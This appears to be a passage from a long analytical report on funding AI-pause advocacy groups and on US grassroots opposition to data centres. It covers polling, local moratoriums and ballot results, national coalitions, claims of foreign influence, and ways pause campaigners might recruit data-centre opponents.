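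The Australians have a point, but it doesn't fully answer a donor who can choose between the international PauseAI and PauseAI US. If American organising is three times as useful per supporter, PauseAI would be the better choice only if it won each supporter for less than a third of what PauseAI US spends. Neither group publishes the numbers needed to check that. Tax can also decide the choice. Another reader was interested in PauseAI US partly because it is a registered American charity and most of the money they wanted to give was in an account suited to such charities.

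A second objection is that the groups overstate what they achieve. In a comment on PauseAI UK's review of its year, the person who had counted its marchers again said the chapter should keep getting funded but asked for evidence behind some of its political claims. For example, the review said that a screening in Parliament of a documentary about AI legislation had helped to inform MPs and peers, but the commenter remembered hearing that only one or two MPs had come. A funder who discovers a discrepancy like this will probably doubt the chapter's other claims too, including those that deserve credit.

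Both organisations have lost at least one possible donor over the dispute about PauseAI US's director. One of the people she criticised said he would never donate to PauseAI US while she was associated with it, or to PauseAI while it kept the same name and didn't fully describe the two groups' shared history. He still tells other people to donate to PauseAI US if it fits their values. Another reader looked through her posts after seeing his complaint and found much of what she wrote appealing, but was still undecided about donating. Confrontation may therefore attract some donors as well as put others off.

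The most serious objection to funding PauseAI is that it does harm. A commenter passed on one version of this argument from a group chat whose members seemed largely hostile to campaigns for stopping AI. In this version, a movement creates political will, and richer and more skilful actors can then take it over. The AI companies might steer public anger towards rules that protect them from competitors, or a badly designed American ban might leave China alone in the lead. The example in the chat was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the American railway regulator, which critics have long accused of serving the railways. On this view, quiet negotiation with officials would be safer because there would be no mass of supporters to take over.

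The commenter who passed it on thought the danger was real but not large enough to outweigh the benefits. Others replied that the same argument counts against every attempt to regulate AI, since they all need political will from somewhere. To justify staying out, a critic would have to show that a captured regulator is worse than an unregulated race. Da Rui accepted that good intentions weren't enough and that PauseAI had to show its approach was robust. She listed protections such as support from more than one party and a precise demand, which makes it easier to notice when somebody waters it down. A director of PauseAI Australia described a small success. When he raised a proposal for ethical investment guidelines with other chapters, a colleague who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham version, as they had with greenwashing.

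The CeSIA commenter answered that a public movement on AI is unavoidable, and that it is better to have one that concentrates on catastrophic risks. This is probably the strongest reply to the charge of harm, but it also weakens the case for donating, because if a movement will appear anyway, PauseAI can claim credit only for improving it. On balance, the argument about capture is a good reason to ask about a group's safeguards before giving it $3.5 million, but not to refuse it $300,000, because a group that small has little political will for anyone to capture.

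### Gifts from people who work at AI companies

A group campaigning for an AI pause has to decide whether to take money from people who got rich from AI companies. Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of the companies building the most advanced AI, but not from their founders or most senior executives. The rule lets a worried engineer help while excluding the people who would gain most from softening the group's demands. It does little to limit the group's dependence on the industry's wealth, since an early employee may own shares worth millions.

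American donors can deduct gifts to the arm of Humans in Control that does public education and training, but not gifts to the arm that puts pressure on candidates. In August 2026 it especially wanted gifts to the second arm. It asks for small monthly donations to broaden its donor base, and for larger commitments over several years to pay its staff.

PauseAI US refuses to work with AI companies, which is different from refusing donations from their employees. The donor who liked the director's posts was looking for groups that wouldn't soon be "inundated with Anthropic money", and thought her views on working there made PauseAI US a good candidate. To that donor, the group's lack of appeal to the industry's employees was an advantage. The international PauseAI accepts Google's advertising grant, although it has protested outside the company's AI laboratory. The grant has a face value of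 $120,000 a year, against average spending of less than $200,000, but Google offers the same grant to non-profits of all kinds.

A group that refused donations from AI company employees would still find it hard to avoid AI money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major funders such as Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have much of their wealth invested in AI, in addition to the money that comes from the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. He asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher.

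The problem is worse for pause campaigns than for other safety groups, because their success could cause the crash. A treaty that halted the most advanced development would probably cut the value of the shares that fund much of the field, just when campaigners needed money to make sure governments complied. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter, because funding would be much less useful if AI had stalled. That may be true of funding for research on future systems, but campaigners would still need money to defend a pause.

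Public alarm about AI can also affect political donations without raising money for pause campaigns. Curi reports that viral warnings about catastrophic risk and local opposition to data centres have made it awkward for politicians to accept the AI industry's donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The planned gift was more than 40 times what PauseAI had spent since it began.

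## Local opposition to data centres and the attempts to make it a national movement

A data centre is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software, including AI. The largest cover hundreds of acres and use as much electricity as a city. Opponents often demand a moratorium, a temporary legal ban on building or approving new data centres. Deeda Seed, an environmental campaigner in Utah, says in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* that the issue is agitating even people who have never taken a public stand on anything.

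### Why residents object

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a survey from March 2–18, 2026, in which 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. Fewer (53%) opposed a nuclear power plant there. Majorities in both parties opposed a local data centre, though strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56%) than Republicans (39%).

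In April, Gallup asked people to explain in their own words why they favoured or opposed a local data centre. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, land or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher electricity bills. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself. This focus on resources and local effects is a difficulty for pause campaigners who hope to recruit these opponents. Supporters mostly mentioned jobs.

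Residents worry about bills because a utility that builds new power lines or plants for a data centre may recover some of the cost from all its customers. Cooling the computers can also take a lot of water. A project proposed in the Californian desert could use 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). The industry says its water use is less significant than other industries'. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026), a newsletter article sympathetic to the big AI companies, adds that newer centres recirculate their cooling water and that more of them now generate their own power.

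None of this answers the complaint about secrecy. Developers may talk to officials for months before residents hear of a project. In Caledonia, Wisconsin, Microsoft dropped plans for a 244-acre data centre after 2,000 people signed a petition against rezoning the land. A village trustee complained that even she hadn't been allowed to deal with the company earlier, according to 404 Media's *An Incomplete List of Successful Anti-Data Center Legislation*.

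Some polls find less opposition than Gallup's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49% against local data centres in a survey that ended in March and 61% in one that ended on July 19. The 22-point gap with Gallup in March probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question. Almost everyone in Gallup's survey took a side, but people often stay neutral when they can. In a poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres, 16% opposed one and 27% did neither. Only 8% of opponents of data centres knew of one near their home.

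### From a planning notice to a vote

A developer usually needs local officials to rezone land, annex it or grant a tax break. That normally requires a public vote, which gives opponents a date to organise around, though sometimes at very short notice. One Saturday in late April, Seed learned that the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, would vote two days later on a huge project backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary. She and other activists called their contacts, and about 180 people protested on the morning of the scheduled vote. The county postponed it for a week, and about 1,100 people came to the rescheduled meeting, more than three times as many as joined the King's Cross march. The commissioners approved the project anyway, and some said they had no choice under the law. In June the county passed a six-month moratorium, which came too late to affect the project.

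Opponents in Seattle had more time to organise. Local groups held panel discussions about data centres in the autumn of 2025, before anyone had publicly announced a large project in the city. When news broke in April that four companies wanted to build at least five there, the groups already had a network, which Waging Nonviolence credits with more than 96,000 emails to the city council. That total could represent fewer than 11,000 messages if it counts a message to all nine council members as nine emails. The council unanimously passed a one-year moratorium on June 9.

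Much of the campaigning is done in person. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data centre business of the property firm JLL, told Fortune (2026) that opponents had knocked on doors, handed out shirts or put up yard signs in seven or eight recent deals. A few people have turned to violence. Somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

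Opponents who lose the vote can sue, try to unseat the officials or collect signatures for a referendum. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives the status of several petitions as of April 7.

| Place | Signatures submitted | Valid signatures needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick County, Maryland | 24,053 | 15,611 | 21,029 were valid, enough to proceed |
| Wilmington, Ohio | 1,529 | 1,122 | no decision yet |
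| Joplin, Missouri | about 2,800 | about 5,000 | failed |
| Marana, Arizona | about 2,800 | not given | the clerk rejected them all |
| Mason, Michigan | 700 | not given | the council repealed the ordinance itself |

The clerk in Marana rejected the petitions because they didn't include legal descriptions of the properties. Petitioners in Mason thought a new ordinance on data centres was too weak, but the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting. Volunteers can persuade thousands of neighbours to sign and still lose on a technicality, so advice from someone who has run a petition before is very useful to them.

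### Festus, Missouri

The developer CRG Clayco wanted to build a $6 billion data centre on 360 acres in Festus, a small town near St. Louis. Residents feared higher electricity bills and a massive industrial site next to their homes, and nobody would publicly name the company that was going to operate it. In early March 2026, Mayor Sam Richards said he believed the opponents were a vocal minority, as Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight* reports.

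On March 30 the council approved the plan by six votes to two. Residents packed a meeting the next day to protest against what they called a rushed and opaque process, according to Particle.news' *Festus Voters Oust Four Council Members Over $6 Billion AI Data Center*. Half of the council's eight seats were up for election on April 7.

All four incumbents on the ballot had supported the project, and they all lost to challengers who ran against it. None got more than 35% of the vote, although a union-backed political committee had reportedly spent about $40,000 to help them. Dan Moore, one of the winners, said "People are awake now" in a report carried by NPR Illinois (2026).

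The council was 6–2 in favour and is now 6–2 against, if the newcomers keep their promises and the two members who voted no don't change their minds. But the approval still stood after the election, and a new council can't easily get out of an agreement the old one made. Opponents therefore went to court to void the agreement and the rezoning, alleging secret talks and too little public notice. They also began collecting signatures to recall the mayor.

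Festus residents had an unusually good opportunity to respond because the election came eight days after the decision and voting for a challenger takes a few minutes. No one has published a count of the people who knocked on doors or came to meetings, so the number of activists it took to produce that result is unknown.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

National figures usually come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy. The project tracks grassroots opposition across the United States and adds up the value of data centres that developers have dropped or postponed amid local opposition.

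| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed |
|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | $64 billion |
| All of 2025 | at least $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | about $130 billion, at least 75 projects |

The first two periods overlap, so these totals can't be added together. The 2025 figure, from Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*, includes only projects whose value is public, so in that respect it is an underestimate. But the figures also exaggerate what opponents have achieved, because a $6 billion project that starts a few months late adds as much to the total as it would if the developer abandoned it.

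It is also hard to know how much of a delay is due to opposition. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* warns that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies, since projects also depend on the power supply, regulations and the market. 10a Labs sells detailed versions of these reports, so it benefits if the risk looks serious. Still, unless the method changed a great deal, it cannot alone explain a rise from $64 billion in eleven months to $130 billion in three.

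Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* also found that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled in the quarter, to 833 in 49 states. That is over 16 times the number of local groups PauseAI US says it has founded. Some of the 833 may have only a few members, but they formed without a national organisation advertising for leaders.

### New York's order and the November ballots

On June 4, 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centres, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed a statewide moratorium earlier that year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project she wanted to protect.

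Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had called data centres a matter for local governments, but on July 14 she imposed a moratorium by executive order, without signing the bill.

| | The legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | one year | one year |
| Data centres covered | over 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more |
| Permanent rules | environmental assessments, separate electricity and water rates, labour protections | none comparable |
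| Status on December 2, 2026 | on its way to the governor | in force |

The bill would also require large data centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact existing facilities*). Campaigners kept pressing for it after the order. About 200 people rallied in Lansing (Fingerlakes1, a local news site, 2026, *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*), and state senator Kristen Gonzalez, one of the bill's main sponsors, spoke at another rally on December 2. The bill was still making its way to Hochul's desk that day (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

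So the campaign won a pause within six weeks of the vote, but it was a narrower one, and a governor could lift it without asking the legislature. Some on the left objected even to this. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said the order "kills good-paying union jobs", WAMC (2026) reported.

In the November 3 elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters chose the more restrictive option everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those using more than 25 megawatts.

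The measures differed a good deal in their legal force. The table includes three votes from earlier in the year.

| Place | Month | What was on the ballot | Share on the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | April | voter approval for large tax-incentive districts | 66% |
| Monterey Park, California | June | a ban | 86% |
| Wrightstown, Wisconsin | August | whether voters support data centres (advisory) | 87% |
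| Janesville, Wisconsin | November | voter approval for projects over $450 million on one site | 63% |
| Joliet, Illinois | November | whether the council should approve AI data centres (advisory) | nearly 80% |

The two narrowest results came on measures that could also hold up factories or housing. *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) reports that business groups made that argument in Janesville. It may have persuaded some voters who disliked data centres.

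Opponents won 40 of 41 local votes, but the communities that voted aren't a random sample of the country. Many held a vote because residents had already organised against a project. The results are better evidence of how well opponents do once they get a question onto the ballot than of how a typical town would vote.

Data centres mattered in some larger races too. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Isabel Miller, 2026) quotes a report of a national poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. But other issues came first in Gallup's October ranking of voters' priorities.

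### The Stop Data Centers Coalition

Most of these campaigns started in individual towns and had no national leadership. Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which defends forests in the US South, says the speed of the boom caught many established organisations "flat-footed" and that communities had to start organising on their own.

Food & Water Watch, an environmental non-profit, is trying to connect local campaigns against data centres. In 2025 it wrote to Congress asking for a national moratorium, and more than 230 organisations supported the letter. On June 11, 2026, it launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition with a mass online call. By then more than 500 organisations had joined its demand for a nationwide halt, according to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026).

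A committee of eight organisations coordinates the coalition. Besides Food & Water Watch, the committee includes the progressive political group Our Revolution, Third Act, and state groups from Indiana, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. The coalition recruits mainly by signing up organisations that already have members. It promises them shared information and help with local campaigns, and asks their supporters to urge Congress to pass a national moratorium bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

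Signing up organisations is a fast way to grow on paper. An organisation with 10,000 members can join in an afternoon, but its members may not hear about it for months, if ever. Only "hundreds" of activists attended the launch call, fewer than two for each organisation that had joined. The 500 organisations include health, faith and labour groups as well as opponents of particular projects, and there is no count of how many of the 833 groups on Data Center Watch's list have joined.

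The coalition's state members have plenty of practical experience to share. Food & Water Watch says Citizens Action Coalition has helped Indiana communities stop at least a dozen data centres, and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network and its allies have won at least 17 local moratoriums. Those victories came before the coalition existed, so they show what its members can do without it. Judging the coalition itself would require knowing whether local groups that join it win more often than similar groups that don't.

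A national moratorium also goes further than some residents want. Someone can oppose a data centre near their home without caring whether one is built in another state. Food & Water Watch cites polling by the news site Heatmap in which 70% opposed new data centres near their homes and 61% supported a national moratorium. If those figures are right, most local opponents would support a national moratorium too, though the 49% in the Axios poll suggests that their support isn't firm.

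### Humans First and the protests of July 18

Humans First approaches the same people from the right. Its co-founder Amy Kremer was a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and government spending that emerged in 2009. The group says it is fighting for an "America First AI policy" (Axios, *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*, 2026). Kremer announced a national day of protest for July 18, 2026, which she said was against both data centres and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them" (TechRadar).

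Humans First set the date and left local volunteers to organise the events. It mainly wanted to rally conservatives but said anyone could come, and its organisers were a varied group. Eva Cardona, a first-time activist and self-described "political nomad", organised the event in Tyler, Texas. She was alarmed by unregulated AI and wanted to do more than post on Facebook. A left-leaning man helped lead the protest in Imperial County, California. Spitfire News had reported in March that Humans First was courting leftists in New York while Republicans from Trump's movement quietly ran it. Some protesters may therefore not have known who was behind the events.

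There were 142 protests in 42 states that day, including 18 in Texas. The crowds seem to have been small. Reuters reports about a dozen people in Atlanta, about a dozen in Tyler and around 50 in Imperial County, where it was over 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Local organisers said turnout was lower than expected in Atlanta and some rural areas. A spokesman for Humans First said the group was "thrilled" but had no national count.

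As a very rough estimate, about 1,700 people took part nationwide if the average protest drew a dozen, and about 7,100 if it drew 50. At a dozen each, it would take more than 90 of these protests to match the crowd at the county meeting in Utah.

Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a critic of Humans First, lives a few miles from Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's highest concentration of data centres. He wanted to see a protest near his home, but there wasn't one in the county, so he drove nearly an hour to Charles Town, West Virginia. His account, *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, concludes that Humans First is "at best" off to a slow start. As a critic, he has an obvious reason to be unimpressed, but the turnout figures from Reuters support his conclusion.

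The most likely explanation is that most protesters on July 18 had no upcoming decision to influence, whereas residents in Box Elder County could hope to change a vote that was about to happen in front of them. Starting 142 events within about a month of the announcement is still an achievement for a new group. If even half of the local organisers stayed in touch and held a second event, that might matter more than the size of the crowds, but Humans First hasn't published how many did.

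The two national campaigns would find it hard to merge. Kremer and some of the July organisers don't support moratoriums, which are the coalition's central demand. Their demands could all be met without blocking a data centre. They want openness about new projects, protection for water and other resources, well-paid jobs and a way to punish developers who break their promises.

### The claim that China is behind the opposition

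Some in the AI industry say that accounts linked to China are stirring up opposition on social media. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* describes the evidence from pro-AI groups, which is largely posts from late May by accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, along with "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life", Facebook pages run by people in Bangladesh. "Indiana Life" has 44,000 followers and repeatedly posts that data centres will harm the state.

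None of these examples came from China. The groups say that China's proxies and countries within its sphere of influence are also involved, but they admit they can't say exactly how many posts there are. At least two of the posts had a basis in fact. One repeated complaints about a data centre in Georgia that *The New York Times* had covered, and another drew on a prediction by the head of the investment firm BlackRock. A Bangladeshi page that poses as a local one misleads its readers, but its owners may only want the advertising money that angry posts bring in.

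Several Republicans have taken up the accusation. In June, officials wrote to the FBI director asking for an investigation into foreign influence. O'Leary has accused China of spreading misinformation about his project in Utah, and the chairman of a House committee has accused American non-profits of taking Chinese money to stir up opposition.

Opponents of data centres call claims of outside influence a distraction. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in northern Virginia, says she knows the opposition is organic because people all over the country call her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA says companies always blame "outside agitators" when they want to avoid criticism. Food & Water Watch says people don't need foreigners to explain why their electricity bills have gone up.

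The opponents have the better case, but the polls they cite don't prove it. A 71% majority against data centres doesn't show where people got the idea. Since few opponents know of a data centre near their home, most must have formed their view from the news, friends or social media, and foreign posts could have had some effect on them. Such posts are much less likely to have filled a fairground in Utah or decided the election in Festus, where residents were reacting to a project in their own town. Payment records, or proof that one operator with ties to Beijing controls many of the accounts, would make the industry's claim more credible.

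## Recruiting data-centre opponents to the campaign for a pause

People who fight data centres already do much of what pause groups find hard to get from their own supporters. They go to public meetings, talk to their neighbours and press officials who have a decision to make. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025, where the usual audience was about three people. Hundreds came to oppose a billion-dollar data centre, and more than 100 spoke, in a session that ran past 2 a.m. Six months later, the largest AI safety protest in American history up to then drew about 200 people to San Francisco.

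If a campaign gains one volunteer per 20,000 video views, recruiting five of those 100 speakers would add as many volunteers as 100,000 views. People mostly join movements through somebody they know, so each of the five might also bring a neighbour.

Data-centre opponents would skip only part of the funnel, though. They may have more experience of speaking at meetings than someone who has watched hours of videos about superintelligence, but they may never have heard the case for a pause. Andy Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but disputes many claims about data centres' environmental impact, points to a Heatmap poll that asked opponents to explain their views in their own words. Very few mentioned anything that AI safety campaigners worry about. A pause group at a hearing therefore has to do the persuading that a video would otherwise have done.

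No group appears to have published the share of data-centre opponents it approached who then joined the campaign, or wrote or marched for a pause. The available material consists of a few first-hand accounts and a lot of argument.

### What a local ban leaves running

A local data-centre moratorium and an AI pause are both temporary bans, but on very different things. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez falls somewhere between them.

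| | Local moratorium | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | a town, county or state | Congress | governments, usually by treaty |
| What has to stop | new data centres in that area | new data centres in the United States | development of the most capable general-purpose AI |
| What can continue | building elsewhere, and AI development | building abroad, and AI development in existing data centres | use of existing chatbots, and work on narrow systems |
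| When it ends | usually after a fixed period | when Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation | when someone can show that the systems are safe |

Developers can take a blocked project elsewhere. Understanding AI reports that one developer withdrew its plan for a data centre in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one about a hundred miles north in Stokes County. A reader objected that the new site covered 1,800 acres and the old one 120, so the second plan may not be a replacement for the first. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants a national ban, mentions a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line.

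Many residents count it as a win if a developer builds its data centre elsewhere. Wanda España joined a protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, but told Spitfire News that she uses Microsoft's AI assistant at work. She objects to the sudden spread of enormous data centres, which she considers unnecessary, and could keep using the assistant if they were all built in another county.

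Even a ban that developers couldn't get around would do little to slow AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Masley cites, estimates that if one state banned data centres for a year and nobody built the blocked ones elsewhere, AI progress would be delayed by about 5 to 10 hours. If all 50 states did the same and the delays added up, the total would be 250 to 500 hours, or roughly 10 to 21 days. This sum is crude because a nationwide ban could also block new sites for training the most advanced models, and few states have such sites.

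Companies do that training at perhaps a dozen campuses, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. Many other data centres run finished models for customers. Blocking those makes AI slower and more expensive to use while the companies keep developing the next model, which is almost the opposite of what a pause would do. Local bans could also make a treaty harder to enforce. Inspectors can find a few gigantic campuses quite easily, and Masley worries about anything that encourages companies to spread their computers over many smaller buildings.

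The demands of data-centre opponents and pause campaigners overlap most near the campuses where AI is trained. Masley gives the example of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which has angered many of its neighbours. Stopping an expansion there would directly affect AI development, so a pause group with few volunteers might do best to start in places like that.

### Ways of approaching opponents

A public hearing is a good place to meet data-centre opponents, but an organiser would probably get further by talking about extinction in the corridor or at a stall outside, since the officials in the hearing can only decide about zoning or a tax break. At the rate of PauseAI Australia's festival stall, an organiser would need 17 conversations for each small action, such as a selfie for a petition. People who have given up an evening for a hearing should be easier to interest than festival-goers, but they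 will expect something definite to do next. PauseAI tells its local organisers to have a plan before they look for volunteers and to let volunteers help plan events, which suits people who have just run their own campaign.

Another approach is to join a coalition around a demand that both sides can support, and Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill is the obvious candidate. It would ban data-centre construction until Congress passed its AI legislation, which would give residents a reprieve and AI safety groups something to bargain with. The bill can bring the groups together even if it doesn't pass. It has very little chance of passing for now, and one experienced forecaster rated its chances "less than zero", according to Understanding AI.

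A coalition can also start locally. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* describes the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which wants a treaty between the United States and China. Its members include an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each, though many of those union members may not know that their union has joined. The paper names no data-centre group among the coalition's members, so the coalition is more a model for recruiting data-centre opponents than an example of it.

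Humans in Control discusses data centres alongside jobs, child safety, scams and surveillance, and then raises the possibility that people lose control of future systems. Because the group raises loss of control with everybody, a resident who comes because of her electricity bill has less reason to feel that someone has changed the subject. But a talk that covers so many subjects may leave little time for loss of control, which matters most for a pause. Humans in Control hasn't said how many of its volunteers came from data-centre campaigns.

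PauseAI Australia answers questions about data centres and then returns to the risk of extinction, which keeps the focus on extinction better than listing several concerns does. This takes tact, because someone who asked about water and got an answer about extinction may feel ignored. The chapter still attracts many people with other priorities, so the method evidently doesn't keep them all away.

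PauseAI's leaders are warier of alliances. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the activist Bill Moyer's view that a movement needs four roles: citizens who treat the problem as a normal thing to worry about, change agents who organise them, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the public agenda. They want PauseAI to be a change agent and see groups that build on general anti-AI feeling as rebels. Parts of the AI industry portray local data-centre groups as saboteurs or foreign agents, and da Rui and Fournes fear that PauseAI would lose its credibility if people saw it as a rebel too.

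In practice, this policy limits PauseAI's alliances more than its recruitment, since individuals can join whatever their reasons, and the group did march with Pull the Plug. But the policy still makes recruitment harder, because a resident's closest political friends are probably in her local data-centre group, and they are the people most likely to come to a pause meeting with her.

### Humans First in Kenilworth

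The best-documented attempt to connect AI safety with data-centre opposition comes from Humans First, the group behind the protests of July 18, 2026. It doesn't ask for a pause. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that the group began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, which also gave it a start-up loan. In May, more than 60 people loyal to President Trump signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release, according to Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The group then turned to data centres.

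One of its protests took place in Kenilworth, where the company CoreWeave is building a $1.8 billion data centre. A local group, the Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, was already fighting the project, and more than 100 residents had packed a council meeting in June. Renee Spaziani, who helped lead the protest, told Transformer that she had twice seen an advert for the national day on Facebook and decided that Kenilworth needed more attention. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for adverts on Facebook, only posts inviting local groups to sign up.

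Between 30 and 50 people came to the protest, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. The protesters who spoke to Transformer's reporter seemed to know little about Humans First except its name. The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* reports that Jennifer Wilkes, an activist from a nearby town, didn't recognise even the name. According to Spitfire News, the protesters wanted to recall and replace the council members who had voted for the project.

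Humans First added one more protest to its national total, and the residents got some coverage from national publications. But hardly any of these protesters seem to have heard the group's argument about dangerous AI. Sharing a date and a name with a local group takes little effort, but on this evidence it brings people to the event without recruiting them to the cause. Humans First told Transformer that it would start training organisers more deliberately, and it announced a bus tour for September. Both would give it more chances to make its argument in person.

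### From a building site to a treaty

Humans First had already published an agenda for that kind of conversation, a town hall in New York in March 2026. The group planned to explain how it saw the future of AI and what the industry was spending on the state's politics. People could then raise their own concerns, write them down for delivery to politicians in Washington on March 25, and meet others who wanted to act.

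A pause group could adapt this for a town with a new data centre, though it would probably do better to let the residents speak first. One of them might have a story like that of Alyssa Magnifico, a 22-year-old who joined the Kenilworth protest. She learned of the project when construction started about 200 feet from her house.

The organiser begins with the opponent's complaint that nobody asked her about the data centre. If she adds that it will drain the town's water, the organiser explains that, on the evidence, data centres use a great deal of electricity and can push up bills, but often use less water than people fear. Da Rui and Fournes make a similar complaint about AI companies, that they are racing towards superintelligence without democratic consent. The organiser can point out that the public had no more say in that plan than the opponent had in the data centre.

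The organiser then has to tell Magnifico something new, that the leading companies are trying to build AI far more capable than people and many experts doubt that anyone could control it. Her case helps to explain why the answer is a treaty. She lives in Union, just across the border from Kenilworth, so the council that approved the data centre doesn't answer to her. Similarly, one country's decision to build superintelligence would affect people everywhere who had no vote on it.

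Finally, the organiser asks her to write to her representative about what happened on her street and why she wants a pause, and invites her to a meeting the following week. If 70% of the remaining listeners agreed at each of the four steps (the link to consent, the danger, the treaty and the letter), 24% of all listeners would write.

Campaigners probably lose most people when they argue that advanced AI is dangerous. Magnifico and her friends don't use generative AI, and Masley thinks the anger at data centres often strengthens a belief that AI is useless. To someone who believes this, a warning about superintelligence sounds like advertising for AI companies. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about AI and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Organisers might have to show people what current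 models can do before discussing future ones.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against opening with extinction, citing a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. The survey found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked about it more. It doesn't show that the warnings caused the fall, and YouGov found concern about AI ending humanity rising among American liberals. The advice is still sensible, because a resident who has come to talk about her street will be more willing to listen once somebody has listened to her.

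### Whether the message survives

Campaigners disagree about whether to approach people through local grievances. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects a movement that takes up everyone's complaints to eventually stop campaigning on extinction risk. He also thinks the demands that attract supporters, such as data-centre moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy. Alex McCoy, who then led the left-wing half of Humans First, replied that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that have organised will shape the law.

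McCoy is right that staying out of the argument won't keep it focused on extinction, but that doesn't answer Leicht's worry about what a pause group's own members would ask for if most of them came from data-centre campaigns. If 30 people in a chapter of 50 joined because of a local project, they could outvote the rest on what to do next. PauseAI is partly protected because every chapter must accept a set of shared positions, but a looser coalition has no such requirement.

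Masley has a different worry, that voters may see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as the toughest on AI, even if another candidate wants strict rules for the most dangerous models. After a moratorium passes, those rules may look like an unnecessary second AI bill. Masley admits being unsure about this, and Sanders is a counterexample, having sponsored both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence. But most politicians will spend less time on AI than Sanders, so the worry seems reasonable for them.

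### Party politics

Data-centre opponents include many people from both parties, so recruiting them should help a pause group avoid becoming partisan. In Kenilworth, Wilkes, who supports Trump, stood beside Tony Faber, who runs a small anti-Trump protest on a local highway. They could work together because both wanted to stop the same data centre.

Humans First found this much harder to do nationally. It started with a left-wing and a right-wing coalition, and dozens of people from both sides met in a New York church hall in March. A month later, the group announced that it had become an organisation of grassroots conservatives led by Amy Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory but "just wasn't going to work", and said the left and the right use different words and operate in different ways. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped start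 the group and liked its independence from both parties, quit over the split.

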